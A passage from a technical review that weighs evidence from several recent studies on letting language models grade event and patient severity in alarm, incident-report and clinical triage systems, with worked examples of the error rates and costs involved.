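Wang proposes three safeguards but reports no test of them. The software would escalate an event if the anomaly score is above 2.0 and the language model reports low severity. It would also query the model again when a diagnosis cites fewer than two numbers, and send any diagnosis with a grounding score below 0.5 to a person.

The automatic escalation is sensible because the final decision follows a fixed rule. But it covers only low severity, while the definition of a safety-critical case also includes medium. Suppose the engine with a score of 2.6 gets a diagnosis of medium severity that cites two temperatures, lists an indicator and states a confidence of 0.7. The diagnosis would score 0.75 and count as well grounded, and none of the three safeguards would catch it.

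The threshold for human review is also too low to catch the most common combination of faults. A diagnosis with a mismatched severity and no sensor values scores 0.5 if it passes the other two checks, so it goes back to the model but not to a person. The second answer might add the sensor values but keep the mismatched severity. A stricter version would treat the grade implied by the anomaly score as a minimum, which the language model could raise but not lower.

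### One gas leak in six languages

A language model can also give the same event different grades. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested how language affects the grade, using 100 short disaster reports. ChatGPT wrote the reports in English, and translation software translated them into 29 other languages. A very small model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then graded each version on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical", with instructions in the same language as the report.

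One report described a major gas leak in a residential area and called for evacuation and repair teams at once. The table shows the grades of this report and two others.

| Language | Major gas leak | Rapidly rising rivers | Wind with minor damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Critical | Medium | High |
| Spanish | High | High | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical | Low | Low |
| Marathi | Low | Critical | Medium |
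| Chinese | Medium | High | Not urgent |
| Amharic | Not urgent | Not urgent | No usable label |

Ticona and Anastasopoulos chose these examples because their grades disagreed so much, which makes the examples worse than average. But even the English column is wrong, since it grades minor wind damage above rivers that threaten homes.

The translations probably caused some of the disagreement. The Chinese version of the gas leak report, for example, can be read as an "atmosphere leak". The model was also weak in many of the languages. It returned a usable label for at least 80% of the reports in only 14 of the 30. Larger models should do better, but they may still have trouble. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study of health messages in six South Asian languages, in which models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 did worse when people typed the messages in Roman letters.

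The paper also reports that human annotators graded consistently across languages, but its published figures don't clearly support this. The human result it quotes comes from a chart in which 28.6% of the reports labelled critical in English became "not urgent" in translation. The human and model charts may be swapped, so the comparison with people is uncertain.

This setup differs from an alarm system because the reports are invented and come without sensor readings, and the grades measure urgency rather than severity. The finding matters most where a language model grades events from written notes and the staff write in several languages. Translating everything into English first would help only if the translation kept the urgency. Outsiders may also write some of the text the model reads, and that text can sway any label the model controls.

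### Five readings of the same police log

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, divided nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force into 3,850 segments. They ran a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters on each segment to grade the evidence of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness as none, weak, moderate or strong. They repeated the same question about each segment five times at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the answers.

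The model was very consistent when it found no evidence. When it found strong evidence, all five runs agreed in only about half to two-thirds of segments, depending on the type of vulnerability. Some runs on the same segment differed by two or more grades. The "moderate" grade was the majority answer in only 84 of 15,400 cases, and the runs agreed least there. Relins and Birks eventually replaced the four grades with "no evidence", "strong evidence" and "uncertain".

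Taking a majority vote over several runs corrects occasional slips but helps little with close calls. If a model labels a critical event correctly in 90% of runs, a single run misses it 10% of the time, and a vote over five independent runs misses it less than 1% of the time. If the model is correct in only 60% of runs, the vote still misses the event 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run. Even at temperature zero, a small change in wording could change the label in a close call.

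Voting doesn't correct a consistent bias either. In the combined labels, 12.8% of incidents showed some evidence of substance misuse. After Relins and Birks reviewed 250 segments by hand and adjusted for the errors they found, the estimate fell to 5.0%. They agreed with the model on 16 of the 34 reviewed segments it had labelled as strong evidence of substance misuse. They argue against using such labels to prioritise individual cases, even when the labels combine several runs.

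Police logs resemble alarm centre notes more than engine data does, because operators write them quickly and in shorthand. But the grades measure the strength of the evidence rather than the severity of the event, and there can be strong evidence of a minor problem. The model was also small, and the researchers kept its temperature high to reveal uncertain cases.

### A new version of the same model

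A supplier's update can move every label in one direction. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this for essay marking, where "severity" means how strictly a marker grades. Twelve language models each marked 977 Brazilian exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons showed how the average mark changed between an older model and its successor:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark |
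|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They also followed no pattern, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

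A test of how well a model ranks cases could easily miss such a change. The correlation with human marks was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer version ranked the essays about equally well while marking them 133 points lower. The drop would matter for a severity label with a fixed cut-off. If a language model scored events from 0 to 100 and software labelled anything above 80 critical, a drop of the same relative size would take about 13 points off a typical score, and an event that used to score 90 would no longer be labelled critical.

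Sunkavalli also found that marking the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. A plant could run the same test on recorded events, but it should save the old version's answers in case the supplier cuts off access to that version. This happened to Sunkavalli with Sonnet 4 during the study.

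Essay marking resembles alarm handling less than the other two tasks do, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to alarms. An essay has no objectively correct mark, but an engineer can often establish later how serious a fault was. With three or four severity classes, a small shift would also change only the labels near a boundary. Because Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one hosting service, the changes may come partly from that service's software rather than from the models.

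### How well recent models separate grades

The models in the language and police studies were small, so those studies may overstate the problem for newer ones. *PhysDox*, the benchmark of plans for body-sensor studies, tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its main measure was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three grades (valid, slightly flawed and fatally flawed). DeepSeek V4 Flash scored highest, reaching 53.0 out of 100 with a vote over three runs. A simple keyword count scored 43.0, although its thresholds had been tuned on the test answers. GPT-5.5 scored no higher than 38.5.

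Experts caught at least 92.6% of the fatal flaws in every category, but DeepSeek missed 76 fatally flawed plans. For 41 of them, its reasoning did not mention the flaw. For the other 35, its reasoning mentioned the flaw but understated its severity, for example by calling a sampling rate that ruined the experiment "suboptimal". An operator might catch the second kind of error by reading the explanation, but not by looking only at the grade.

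Macro-F1 can be misleading when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. GPT-5.5 missed 61 fatal flaws, 15 fewer than DeepSeek. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, avoiding those 15 misses outweighs up to 285 false alarms, and GPT-5.5 could have raised at most 249. It would be the better choice at that ratio despite its much lower macro-F1. Calling every plan fatally flawed would do less harm than using either model, because more than half of the plans were. In a plant where one event in 100 is critical, flagging everything would be useless, and the ranking of the models could change too.

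When DeepSeek's three runs gave the same grade, it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% when they didn't. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful basis for a review flag, but a plant couldn't treat a unanimous grade as settled, because about one in five was wrong.

Other evidence is more favourable to language models. GPT-4o had higher recall than any trained classifier on one of the Modbus datasets. Ticona and Anastasopoulos also cite two studies of emergency medicine in English. In one, language models judged urgency about as well as untrained staff but less well than trained emergency doctors. In the other, commercial models accurately graded patients' urgency from real conversations. Language models may do better on such tasks because a patient's own words often describe how serious the problem is, while an engine's readings don't.

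## Hospital incident reports sorted by a trained severity model

Radiotherapy departments collect staff reports of errors and near misses and must pick out the serious ones. Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, trained a text classifier called BlueBERT to do this. BlueBERT estimates how likely each report is to be high-severity and generates no text, so a department could add a language model to explain the grades without letting it set them. The study did not include an explanatory model, so it tests only the part of the separated design that decides the label. The accuracy of a protected label still depends on the classifier and the human grades it was trained on.

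### Two collections and two severity scales

The larger collection has 7,094 reports from 2012 to 2020, all from the researchers' department at the University of Washington. A weekly panel of physicists, physicians, therapists and treatment planners graded each report from 0 to 4 for the harm the incident caused or could have caused. The researchers counted the 15.6% of reports graded 3 or 4 as high-severity.

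The smaller collection, SAFRON, belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency and contains reports from more than 50 facilities. Only 571 of the reports have a severity grade, on a six-step scale from "minor" to "critical". The researchers counted every grade above "minor" as high-severity, which covered 34.2% of the graded reports.

The same event can get different severity grades on different hospitals' scales. In one Washington report, a planner had scheduled five sessions of radiation to a patient's neck instead of the prescribed three, and therapists caught the error before the patient arrived. The panel gave it a 3. The hospital network in *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* uses a scale from "no harm" to "death", on which the same report would presumably get the lowest grade.

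### Moving a classifier to other hospitals

The baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that used weighted word counts. BlueBERT also uses word order and had already been trained on medical abstracts and hospital notes. The researchers compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-severity report higher than a randomly chosen low-severity one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

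| Model | AUROC on Washington reports | AUROC on SAFRON reports |
|---|---|---|
| SVM trained on Washington reports | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT trained on Washington reports | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT trained on Washington, then SAFRON reports | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The word-count SVM did as well as BlueBERT on the Washington reports, but neither model was much use on SAFRON until it was trained on SAFRON reports. Before that, the SVM scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, though with only 115 test reports the difference could be chance. If a hospital had imported either classifier without retraining it and locked its labels, the locked grades would have been close to random.

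Further training on about 340 graded SAFRON reports raised BlueBERT's AUROC to 0.78. Beidler and colleagues attribute the gain to transfer learning, in which a model reuses what it learned from a larger collection. But they don't report results for a model trained on SAFRON alone, so the SAFRON grades may account for most of it. The extra training may also have made the model worse on reports from other systems. On 13 reports from another American reporting system, the Washington-only version had an average AUROC of 0.95 and the adapted version had 0.62, though 13 reports are too few to confirm a decline.

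### What an alert rate means for staff

The alert rate is the share of reports that the classifier flags as high-severity. A department can choose it by moving the cut-off on the classifier's score. Beidler and colleagues tested the adapted BlueBERT on SAFRON at rates of 20% and 50%. Per 100 reports, their counts come to:

| | 20% alert rate | 50% alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity, flagged | 16 | 27 |
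| Low-severity, flagged | 4 | 23 |
| High-severity, missed | 18 | 7 |
| Low-severity, not flagged | 62 | 43 |

At 20%, only 4 of the 20 flagged reports are false alarms, so staff waste little time, but more than half of the serious reports go unflagged. At 50%, staff read 30 more reports and find 11 more serious ones. A missed report waits a few days if the weekly panel still reads everything, but it may never be investigated if nobody reads the unflagged reports.

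If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should read all 100 reports, because even the last 50 contain 7 serious ones, or about one for every six false alarms. A lower alert rate makes sense only when staff don't have time to read them all, and then the classifier's score is most useful for deciding what they read first.

These counts also depend on a third of the reports being serious. If only 10 in 1,000 were serious, and the classifier separated serious reports from the rest equally well, the cut-off that gave the 50% rate would catch about 8 of them and raise about 350 false alarms.

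An older study, *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017), shows the same effect in real data. Its classifiers were trained on equal numbers of reports from four risk grades. In a test with equal numbers, 92.3% of the reports labelled "extreme risk" were extreme. In a realistic sample of 4,837 reports, only 25 were extreme. Recall stayed at 84%, but precision fell to 11.2%, so 21 reports were correctly labelled extreme and about 167 were wrongly labelled extreme.

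### How well people agree on the grades

Beidler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than two dozen employees of the Washington department graded 59 reports on its 0 to 4 scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.376. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people grading at random would disagree on 50 reports out of 100, an alpha of 0.376 corresponds to about 31 disagreements. On ordered scales, some versions of alpha count a gap of two grades as worse than a gap of one. The earlier study called 0.376 "fair" agreement, but *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which compares clinicians' ratings of chatbots, requires at least 0.70 before it treats ratings as reliable.

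The classifier's training grades are probably better than an alpha of 0.376 suggests, because they came from a panel that discussed each report rather than from individuals. But the 59 reports had been edited for clarity, so individuals might agree less on the originals. Alpha also doesn't measure whether the grades are right, since people can agree on a mistake.

Merging levels doesn't necessarily make ratings more reliable. In *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*, reducing five levels to three lowered alpha from 0.580 to 0.545. Raters can agree more often with fewer levels, but they are also more likely to agree by chance.

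Some reports don't contain enough information for anyone to grade them. One Washington report records only that staff used the wrong headrest for a single fraction (one session in a course of radiation), which left the patient poorly positioned. A third of the dose may have been off target if the target was in the head and the course had only three sessions, but the headrest probably made little difference if the target was in the hip and there were thirty. The report gives neither the site nor the number of sessions, so Beidler and colleagues couldn't tell whether to grade it 2 or 3, the boundary between low and high severity.

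A language model couldn't recover those facts from the sentence, but it could point out that they are missing. It makes sense to ask the person who filed the report. Until they answer, the system could record the grade as undetermined, and a fixed rule could treat the event as high-severity. The department lets staff add details to reports later. The researchers don't describe removing these additions, so the classifier may have had more information in the tests than it would have when a report first arrived.

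Measured against the panel's grades on the 59 edited reports, the SVM had an AUROC of 0.85, the two versions of BlueBERT had 0.76 and 0.74, and the employees had 0.81. The researchers describe the models as comparable to humans, but the humans in this comparison are individual employees, not the panel. The employees' figure pools ratings from strict and lenient graders, which can lower it even if each person ranked the reports sensibly.

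### Perfect in training, half right in validation

A classifier can also fail on new cases from the hospital where it was trained. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 657 patients in Lille, France. The models used interview transcripts and vital signs to predict how urgently each patient needed care. Three senior doctors set the reference grades. They initially disagreed on 23.6% of patients and resolved those cases by discussion and majority vote.

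| Model | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Reported agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| URGENTIAPARSE | 1.00 | about 0.50 | 90.0% |
| EMERGINET | 0.85 | 0.60 | 82.0% |
| TRIAGEMASTER | about 0.75 | 0.72 | 55.4% |

URGENTIAPARSE got every training case right but only about half of the validation cases, so it had memorised patients instead of learning to grade them. It is a trained text classifier that generates no text, although Lansiaux and colleagues call it a large language model. FlauBERT, a French model of the same type as BlueBERT, converts the transcript into numbers, and a set of decision trees picks the grade. Its poor validation result is therefore a reason for caution about trained classifiers, not evidence against letting a language model grade patients.

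The researchers nevertheless rank URGENTIAPARSE first because it agreed with the doctors 90.0% of the time. They write that they report validation results, but including the training patients, who made up 80% of the total, would give the same figure: 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The reported sensitivity for the two most urgent grades also covers all 90 patients in the study with those grades.

TRIAGEMASTER, a small neural network with a simpler way of representing text, had the highest validation accuracy. Even this result is uncertain, because its 55.4% agreement in the main results is lower than both its training and validation accuracy. URGENTIAPARSE did slightly worse on the validation patients than giving everyone the most common grade, which about 54% of patients had.

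The comparison with nurses is also inconsistent. The researchers write that nurses' grades differed from the doctors' by more than one level in 47 cases, but their results table implies about 330.

If a hospital relied on the 90% figure and locked URGENTIAPARSE's grades, it would misgrade about half of its new patients, even though the grades would be perfectly repeatable and no language model could alter them.

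### Errors that a language model could have noticed

The strict separation of roles therefore preserves mistakes that the language model might have caught. BlueBERT, for example, used only the first 150 tokens of each report, and about one SAFRON report in eight was longer. If a long report mentioned only at the end that the patient had received twice the prescribed dose, the classifier would not receive that sentence and could label the report low-severity. An explain-only language model would receive the whole report but couldn't change the grade. Wang and colleagues' classifier, which ignored word order, gave its highest risk grade to a report about a problem with a death certificate, which a language model would probably have recognised as a paperwork issue.

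The main reply is that engineers can find and fix a stable error. If they run a set of known high-severity reports through BlueBERT, they may find that many of the reports it misses are long. They can attribute those misses to the length limit, because nothing the language model writes affects the label. They can then raise the limit, retrain the classifier and repeat the test to check that it hasn't started missing other reports. Training took Beidler and colleagues eight to ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, so most of the effort goes into getting reliable grades.

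A review flag that sends doubtful labels to a person would also keep some of the language model's benefit. The reply is convincing for common events whose severity someone later establishes, but much weaker in four situations.

Beidler and colleagues note that new equipment and workflows brought new terms and incident types into the Washington reports over nine years. A classifier can't learn to grade a new type of incident until some cases have occurred and people have graded them. A language model with broad medical knowledge might recognise the danger in the first report.

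Gradual drift is easier to handle if people keep grading new cases, and it isn't always severe. In *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) adapted a Llama 3.1 model to give incident reports a priority score, leaving the final grade to a committee. They trained it on the oldest 70% of a Canadian health system's reports from 2017 to 2025 and tested it on the newest 20%. Its average precision, which is 1 when every high-severity report ranks above all the others, was 0.92, about the same as when the reports were divided randomly. This is encouraging evidence that a classifier can stay accurate for years, at least within one institution.

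Errors on critical cases are hard to measure because these cases are rare. Only 4 of the 657 Lille patients were in the most urgent grade, with 3 in the training set and 1 in the validation set. URGENTIAPARSE separated that grade perfectly from the others, but with so few patients this is almost no evidence of its accuracy. A hospital would need around 60 critical cases to measure a recall of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. At the Lille rate, that would take about 10,000 graded patients.

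Chen and colleagues' full dataset has 101,239 reports, but the committee graded only 2,675. The researchers counted the other 98,564 as not high-severity because staff had not escalated them. In the test on this dataset, the top 200 of about 20,000 reports contained 77% of the recorded high-severity events, compared with 21% when the ranking used the severity ratings of the people who filed the reports. But if one in 1,000 of the ungraded reports was high-severity, the record is missing about 99 such events in addition to the 1,037 it contains. A model trained on that record learns to overlook the same events as the staff, and retraining it on the same labels would reinforce the error. A test on the record would also count those misses as correct.

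Chen and colleagues suggest having experts independently review a sample of the reports that staff didn't escalate. If one in 1,000 of those reports described a severe event, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. A hospital could find more by also checking reports where a second model disagrees with the recorded grade. When Wang and colleagues examined their classifier's errors, they found 18 patient deaths that people had failed to grade as extreme risk.

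## Clinical gradings in which the language model votes, supplies inputs or only explains

Medical systems give language models different roles in grading that affects someone's safety. A language model votes on the grade in a system for surgical patients, supplies the values for fixed rules in a system for cancer trials, and only explains the result in a system for ear disease. Unlike alarm systems, these grade patients rather than live events, and nobody has to respond within minutes. But they show how each role affects the grade.

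### A vote on surgical risk

Before an operation, an anaesthetist grades the patient's health on a scale from the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). A class 1 patient is healthy, a class 2 patient has mild disease, a class 3 patient has severe disease, a class 4 patient has disease that constantly threatens life, and a class 5 patient is close to death. Many outpatient surgery centres accept patients only up to a certain class, so a grade that is too low can send someone to a centre that isn't equipped to treat them.

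Pabalan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, combined two models to predict this grade for 3,000 patients at an Arkansas hospital. XGBoost, a decision-tree method similar to LightGBM, learned from the records of 2,000 patients, using more than 400 items such as age, laboratory results and medications. GPT-4o read the clinical notes and chose a class by following the ASA criteria in its prompt, without any training on the hospital's grades. Software then gave each class a score:

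score = 0.30 × XGBoost's probability + 0.70 × GPT-4o's vote

GPT-4o's vote is 1 for the class it chose and 0 for the others. In a hypothetical case, XGBoost gives class 3 a probability of 80% and class 4 a probability of 5%, while GPT-4o chooses class 4. Class 4 scores 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.715 and class 3 scores 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the patient gets class 4.

With these weights, the class GPT-4o chooses scores at least 0.70, and no other class can score more than 0.30. The combined system, or ensemble, should therefore give the same grades as GPT-4o alone, but it doesn't, so the published formula must leave something out.

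The researchers compared the methods on the same 500 validation patients they used to choose the weights. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the published class counts.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one class | Class 4 patients found (of 29) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost alone | 66.2% | 98.0% | 0 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o alone | 66.8% | 98.2% | 13 | 0.642 |
| Ensemble | 66.6% | 98.2% | 13 | 0.574 |
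| Class 3 for everyone | 58.2% | 96.2% | 0 | 0.147 |

The ensemble got 333 grades right and GPT-4o got 334. The gap in macro-F1 is larger, but almost all of it comes from one patient. Only two validation patients were in class 5. GPT-4o identified both and the ensemble identified one, so their F1 scores for that class were 1.00 and 0.67. Macro-F1 averages five classes, so this lowers the ensemble's score by 0.067.

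The software may take a weighted average of the class numbers and round the result. If GPT-4o chose class 5 and XGBoost chose class 3, the average would be 0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 3 = 4.4, which rounds to 4. If GPT-4o chose class 4 instead, the average would be 3.7, which also rounds to 4, so GPT-4o's grade would stand. Under this rule, XGBoost would change a grade only when the models were at least two classes apart. This fits the published results, but a hospital would need to know the actual rule to predict when one model's output can override the other's.

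On the other 500 patients, kept for a final test, the ensemble got 63.0% of grades right (macro-F1 0.530) and GPT-4o got 62.1% (macro-F1 0.493). The difference in accuracy is about five patients, and the confidence intervals for macro-F1 overlap almost completely. This evidence is too weak to support Pabalan and colleagues' claim that the result confirms the contribution of the structured data. They did not run XGBoost alone on these patients. GPT-4o may not have graded all 500, since 62.1% of 500 isn't a whole number.

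### The case for giving the language model a vote

The comparison between the ensemble and XGBoost matters much more. XGBoost placed all 29 class 4 patients, who had life-threatening disease, in class 3. In an explain-only system, those grades would have stood, and GPT-4o would have had to explain why the patients belonged in class 3. With a vote in the ensemble, GPT-4o moved 13 of them to class 4.

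The vote would be worth having even if it wrongly moved many patients into class 4. If missing a class 4 patient is 19 times as bad as one such false upgrade, finding 13 more class 4 patients offsets up to 247 false upgrades. GPT-4o made at most 150, because 16 of its 166 errors were missed class 4 patients. This is stronger evidence against strict separation than anything in the industrial studies.

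XGBoost's results also suggest that accuracy within one class, which Pabalan and colleagues call a critical safety mechanism, is a poor measure of safety here. XGBoost scored 98.0% on it while missing every class 4 patient, because the measure counts a class 4 patient labelled class 3 as correct. Assigning class 3 to every patient would have scored 96.2%.

But GPT-4o read the notes and XGBoost didn't, so GPT-4o's advantage may come from the notes and not from anything special about generated text. A trained text classifier can read notes too. In the earlier studies that Pabalan and colleagues cite, such classifiers had accuracies between 58% and 73%, and the best one beat qualified anaesthetists on several measures. That classifier came from a South Korean health system with very standardised records, so it might do worse in Arkansas. Still, a fair test would compare GPT-4o's vote with a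 classifier trained on the same notes, and Pabalan and colleagues give no results for one on its own.

XGBoost's threshold may also be part of the problem. The researchers report no results with a lower threshold for class 4, so it is unclear how many of the 29 patients a lower one would have caught, or how many false alarms it would have caused.

A hospital could get the same benefit without giving GPT-4o a full vote. Under a raise-only rule, software would take the higher of the two grades and find the same 13 class 4 patients. A review flag would send those patients to an anaesthetist, who has to assign a grade before the operation anyway. How well either option works depends on how many patients GPT-4o wrongly places in class 4, and the published figures give only bounds on that number.

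In another version of the system, XGBoost graded the cases where it was at least 95% confident, and GPT-4o graded the rest after seeing XGBoost's prediction. This version got 63.4% of the validation grades right, fewer than either model alone. The researchers warn that seeing an earlier prediction can anchor the second model to it, which may also have happened to the oil-well reviewer. But GPT-4o also received the structured data in this version, and the researchers had found that it did better with the notes alone.

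### Whether the reference grades are right

In all these figures, the grade given by one anaesthetist on the day of surgery counts as correct. Anaesthetists agree on the exact class only 40% to 60% of the time, so many of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Two anaesthetists from other hospitals graded 50 patients from their records to measure this disagreement locally. Macro-F1 averaged 0.59 across the three pairings of these two and the original anaesthetist. Pabalan and colleagues call this a theoretical ceiling on performance, but its confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.70 is too wide to establish one.

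Class 4 made up 24% of the ratings in this exercise but only 6% of the validation grades. Either the 50 patients were unusually ill or the outside anaesthetists used class 4 more readily. If the latter, the hospital's grades may be too low, and some of GPT-4o's apparent false upgrades may be correct. Having several anaesthetists regrade the patients on whom GPT-4o and the hospital disagreed would help settle this.

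The ensemble also graded only 5 of 13 Spanish-speaking patients correctly in the final test. The group is too small to give a reliable rate, but a hospital that treats many such patients should test the system's accuracy for them before using it.

### Supplying the values for fixed rules

GPT-4o also influenced the surgical grades by extracting diagnoses from the notes, which XGBoost used as some of its inputs. Even a system that ignored GPT-4o's vote would therefore have depended on the diagnoses it extracted. In one of the other versions the researchers tried, XGBoost also took GPT-4o's proposed class as an input and learned how much to rely on it. That version got 67.0% of validation grades right, slightly more than the ensemble.

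*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that screens patients for a hypothetical early trial of a cancer drug. The language model supplies all the inputs but has no vote in the classification. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts seven values, including age, diagnosis and four blood results, from a short description of the patient. Fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. A patient is eligible only if all seven values meet the criteria, and a missing or vague value makes the case ambiguous.

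One test patient had a result of 57 for the liver enzyme SGPT, above the limit of 40, and the system correctly classified the patient as not eligible. The right-hand column below shows what would have happened if Claude had misread the result, assuming that the other six values were acceptable. This error did not occur in the test.

| Step | Correct reading | Invented misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Patient description | SGPT 57 | SGPT 57 |
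| Value extracted | 57 | 37 |
| Rule: no more than 40 | Fails | Passes |
| Result | Not eligible | Eligible |

The rules are the same in both columns and work correctly. An engineer who reran them on the stored value of 37 would get "eligible" every time. A replay test would reveal the error only if it started from the patient description. Software could also check that each extracted number appears in the text. This would catch the 37, but not a number that appears in the text and that the model assigned to the wrong test.

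Missing information is a subtler problem. Another test patient had no bilirubin result, and a third had a description of daily activity but no score on the trial's activity scale. Both cases are ambiguous under the rules. If the model filled in a normal bilirubin or worked out an activity score from the description, the patient could become eligible through a clinical judgement that the designers meant to leave to the investigator. One of the five clinicians who graded the same cases also made this mistake, classifying the patient without an activity score as eligible.

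#### How often extraction goes wrong

TrialTriage classified all 90 test patients correctly, but the test was easy because language models had written the patient descriptions, each two or three sentences long, from the same seven criteria that the rules use. Even for cases this easy, a perfect score on 90 is compatible with an error rate of up to 4%.

The perfect score also came after a correction. At first, the system disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the 30 cases that the Grok model had written. The rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", so Kern added the second term and ran the final test on the same cases. The fault was in the rules this time, and it shows how much fixed rules depend on the wording they receive. The wider rule also risks admitting a patient with one of the few pancreatic cancers that are not adenocarcinomas.

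Extracting facts from real notes is harder. When Pabalan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the notes of 221 patients, it missed about 26% of the facts that anaesthetists had recorded in the preoperative evaluation. About 15% of the facts it reported were not in that evaluation, though some may have come from elsewhere in the patient's notes. The task and the model differ from Kern's, so the rates may not carry over, but they make a near-perfect result on real records seem unlikely.

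Small error rates also add up. If a model reads each value correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven values right for 93% of patients. Early cancer trials typically have more than 60 criteria, and with 60 values the model would get all of them right for only 55% of patients. Many of these errors wouldn't change the result, since reading 20 as 22 doesn't matter when the limit is 40. The main concern is errors near a limit, as in an alarm system, because they can change the result.

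TrialTriage has a good way of handling ambiguous cases. It emails the investigator to ask for the missing value, then runs the extraction and the rules again on the reply. In a test of six ambiguous cases, Kern played the investigator. Four cases became eligible after he supplied the values, and two stayed ambiguous because his replies contained no useful information. The same method would suit incident reports that lack a key fact, such as the one about the wrong headrest. But the language model also reads the reply and determines whether it contains anything useful, so it can make extraction errors at this stage too.

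### Explaining an ear diagnosis

The system for ear disease gives the language model the least control over the result. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for middle-ear disease, describes this system, which Chu and colleagues (2025) built. A neural network classifies a photograph of the eardrum, and a language model explains the classification but can't override it.

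According to the review, this is evidence that such a system is feasible, but the classifier's accuracy does not measure the quality of the explanations. A report can become easier to read without the diagnosis improving. The study also did not establish that the explanations improve decisions in uncertain cases.

Uncertain cases are common in this field. An acute ear infection can look similar to fluid remaining in the ear without an acute infection, and a photograph doesn't show when the pain began. In one study that Chung and colleagues cite, four specialists all agreed on the diagnosis in only 57% of cases, even after the researchers excluded the few that nobody could classify.

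An explain-only model could help in such a case if it received more information than the classifier. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "acute infection" when the patient's record shows that the pain stopped two weeks ago. The model could leave the label unchanged but write that the history doesn't fit it, which would help a doctor notice the mistake. An explain-only model prompted only to justify the label would probably describe the redness and the fluid and leave out the history.

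Chung and colleagues propose checking every statement in an explanation against the patient's record. They would count an invented symptom as an error even if the diagnosis is right, and failing to mention an important conflict would be an error too. They also recommend comparing generated explanations with a plain structured summary, because the summary might help just as much. Developers of an alarm system could make the same comparison, with the sensor readings and violated limits as the summary.

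### How labels and explanations affect the reader

An explanation that does not change the label can still do harm by persuading someone to accept a wrong label or dismiss a right one.

A label can sway people even when it comes without an explanation. In an experiment that Chung and colleagues describe, ten trainee ear specialists diagnosed 71 photographs before and after seeing a model's prediction. Their average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.0%, a net gain of about 50 correct answers out of 710. They might have corrected 50 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 80 and abandoned 30 correct answers. Some of the gain could also come from looking at each photograph twice.

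When clinicians agree with a label they had already seen, their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right. Pabalan and colleagues mention a study of children's surgery in which anaesthetists saw a model's ASA grade before entering their own, and the two matched in 90.7% of cases. They warn that seeing the grade may have biased the anaesthetists, but later cite the same figure as a sign that clinicians will accept automated grades. The warning is the better reading, because agreement would also be high if busy people simply confirmed whatever was on the screen.

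Measuring the effect of the explanation itself takes a different experiment. Researchers would randomly assign readers to get either the label alone or the label with a generated explanation. They would deliberately include wrong labels and count reactions to right and wrong labels separately.

The separate counts matter because overall accuracy can hide the harm. In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 events and gets 90 right, and readers who reject a wrong label always find the right one:

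| | Label alone | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 90) | 85 | 89 |
| Wrong labels rejected (of 10) | 5 | 1 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 90 | 90 |

Readers were right 90 times out of 100 with or without explanations, but those who got explanations caught one wrong label instead of five. If every wrong label they accepted meant a missed critical event, every right label they rejected led to a false alarm, and a missed event counted 19 times as much as a false alarm, the total loss would be 100 without explanations (5 missed events × 19 + 5 false alarms) and 172 with them (9 × 19 + 1). The explanations would therefore make the system considerably worse, even though its accuracy stayed the same.

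An explanation that reports conflicting evidence could instead help people reject wrong labels, and Chung and colleagues argue that this should be its purpose. The student experiment that Lindberg and Christiansson cite showed that readers' confidence is not a substitute for these counts.

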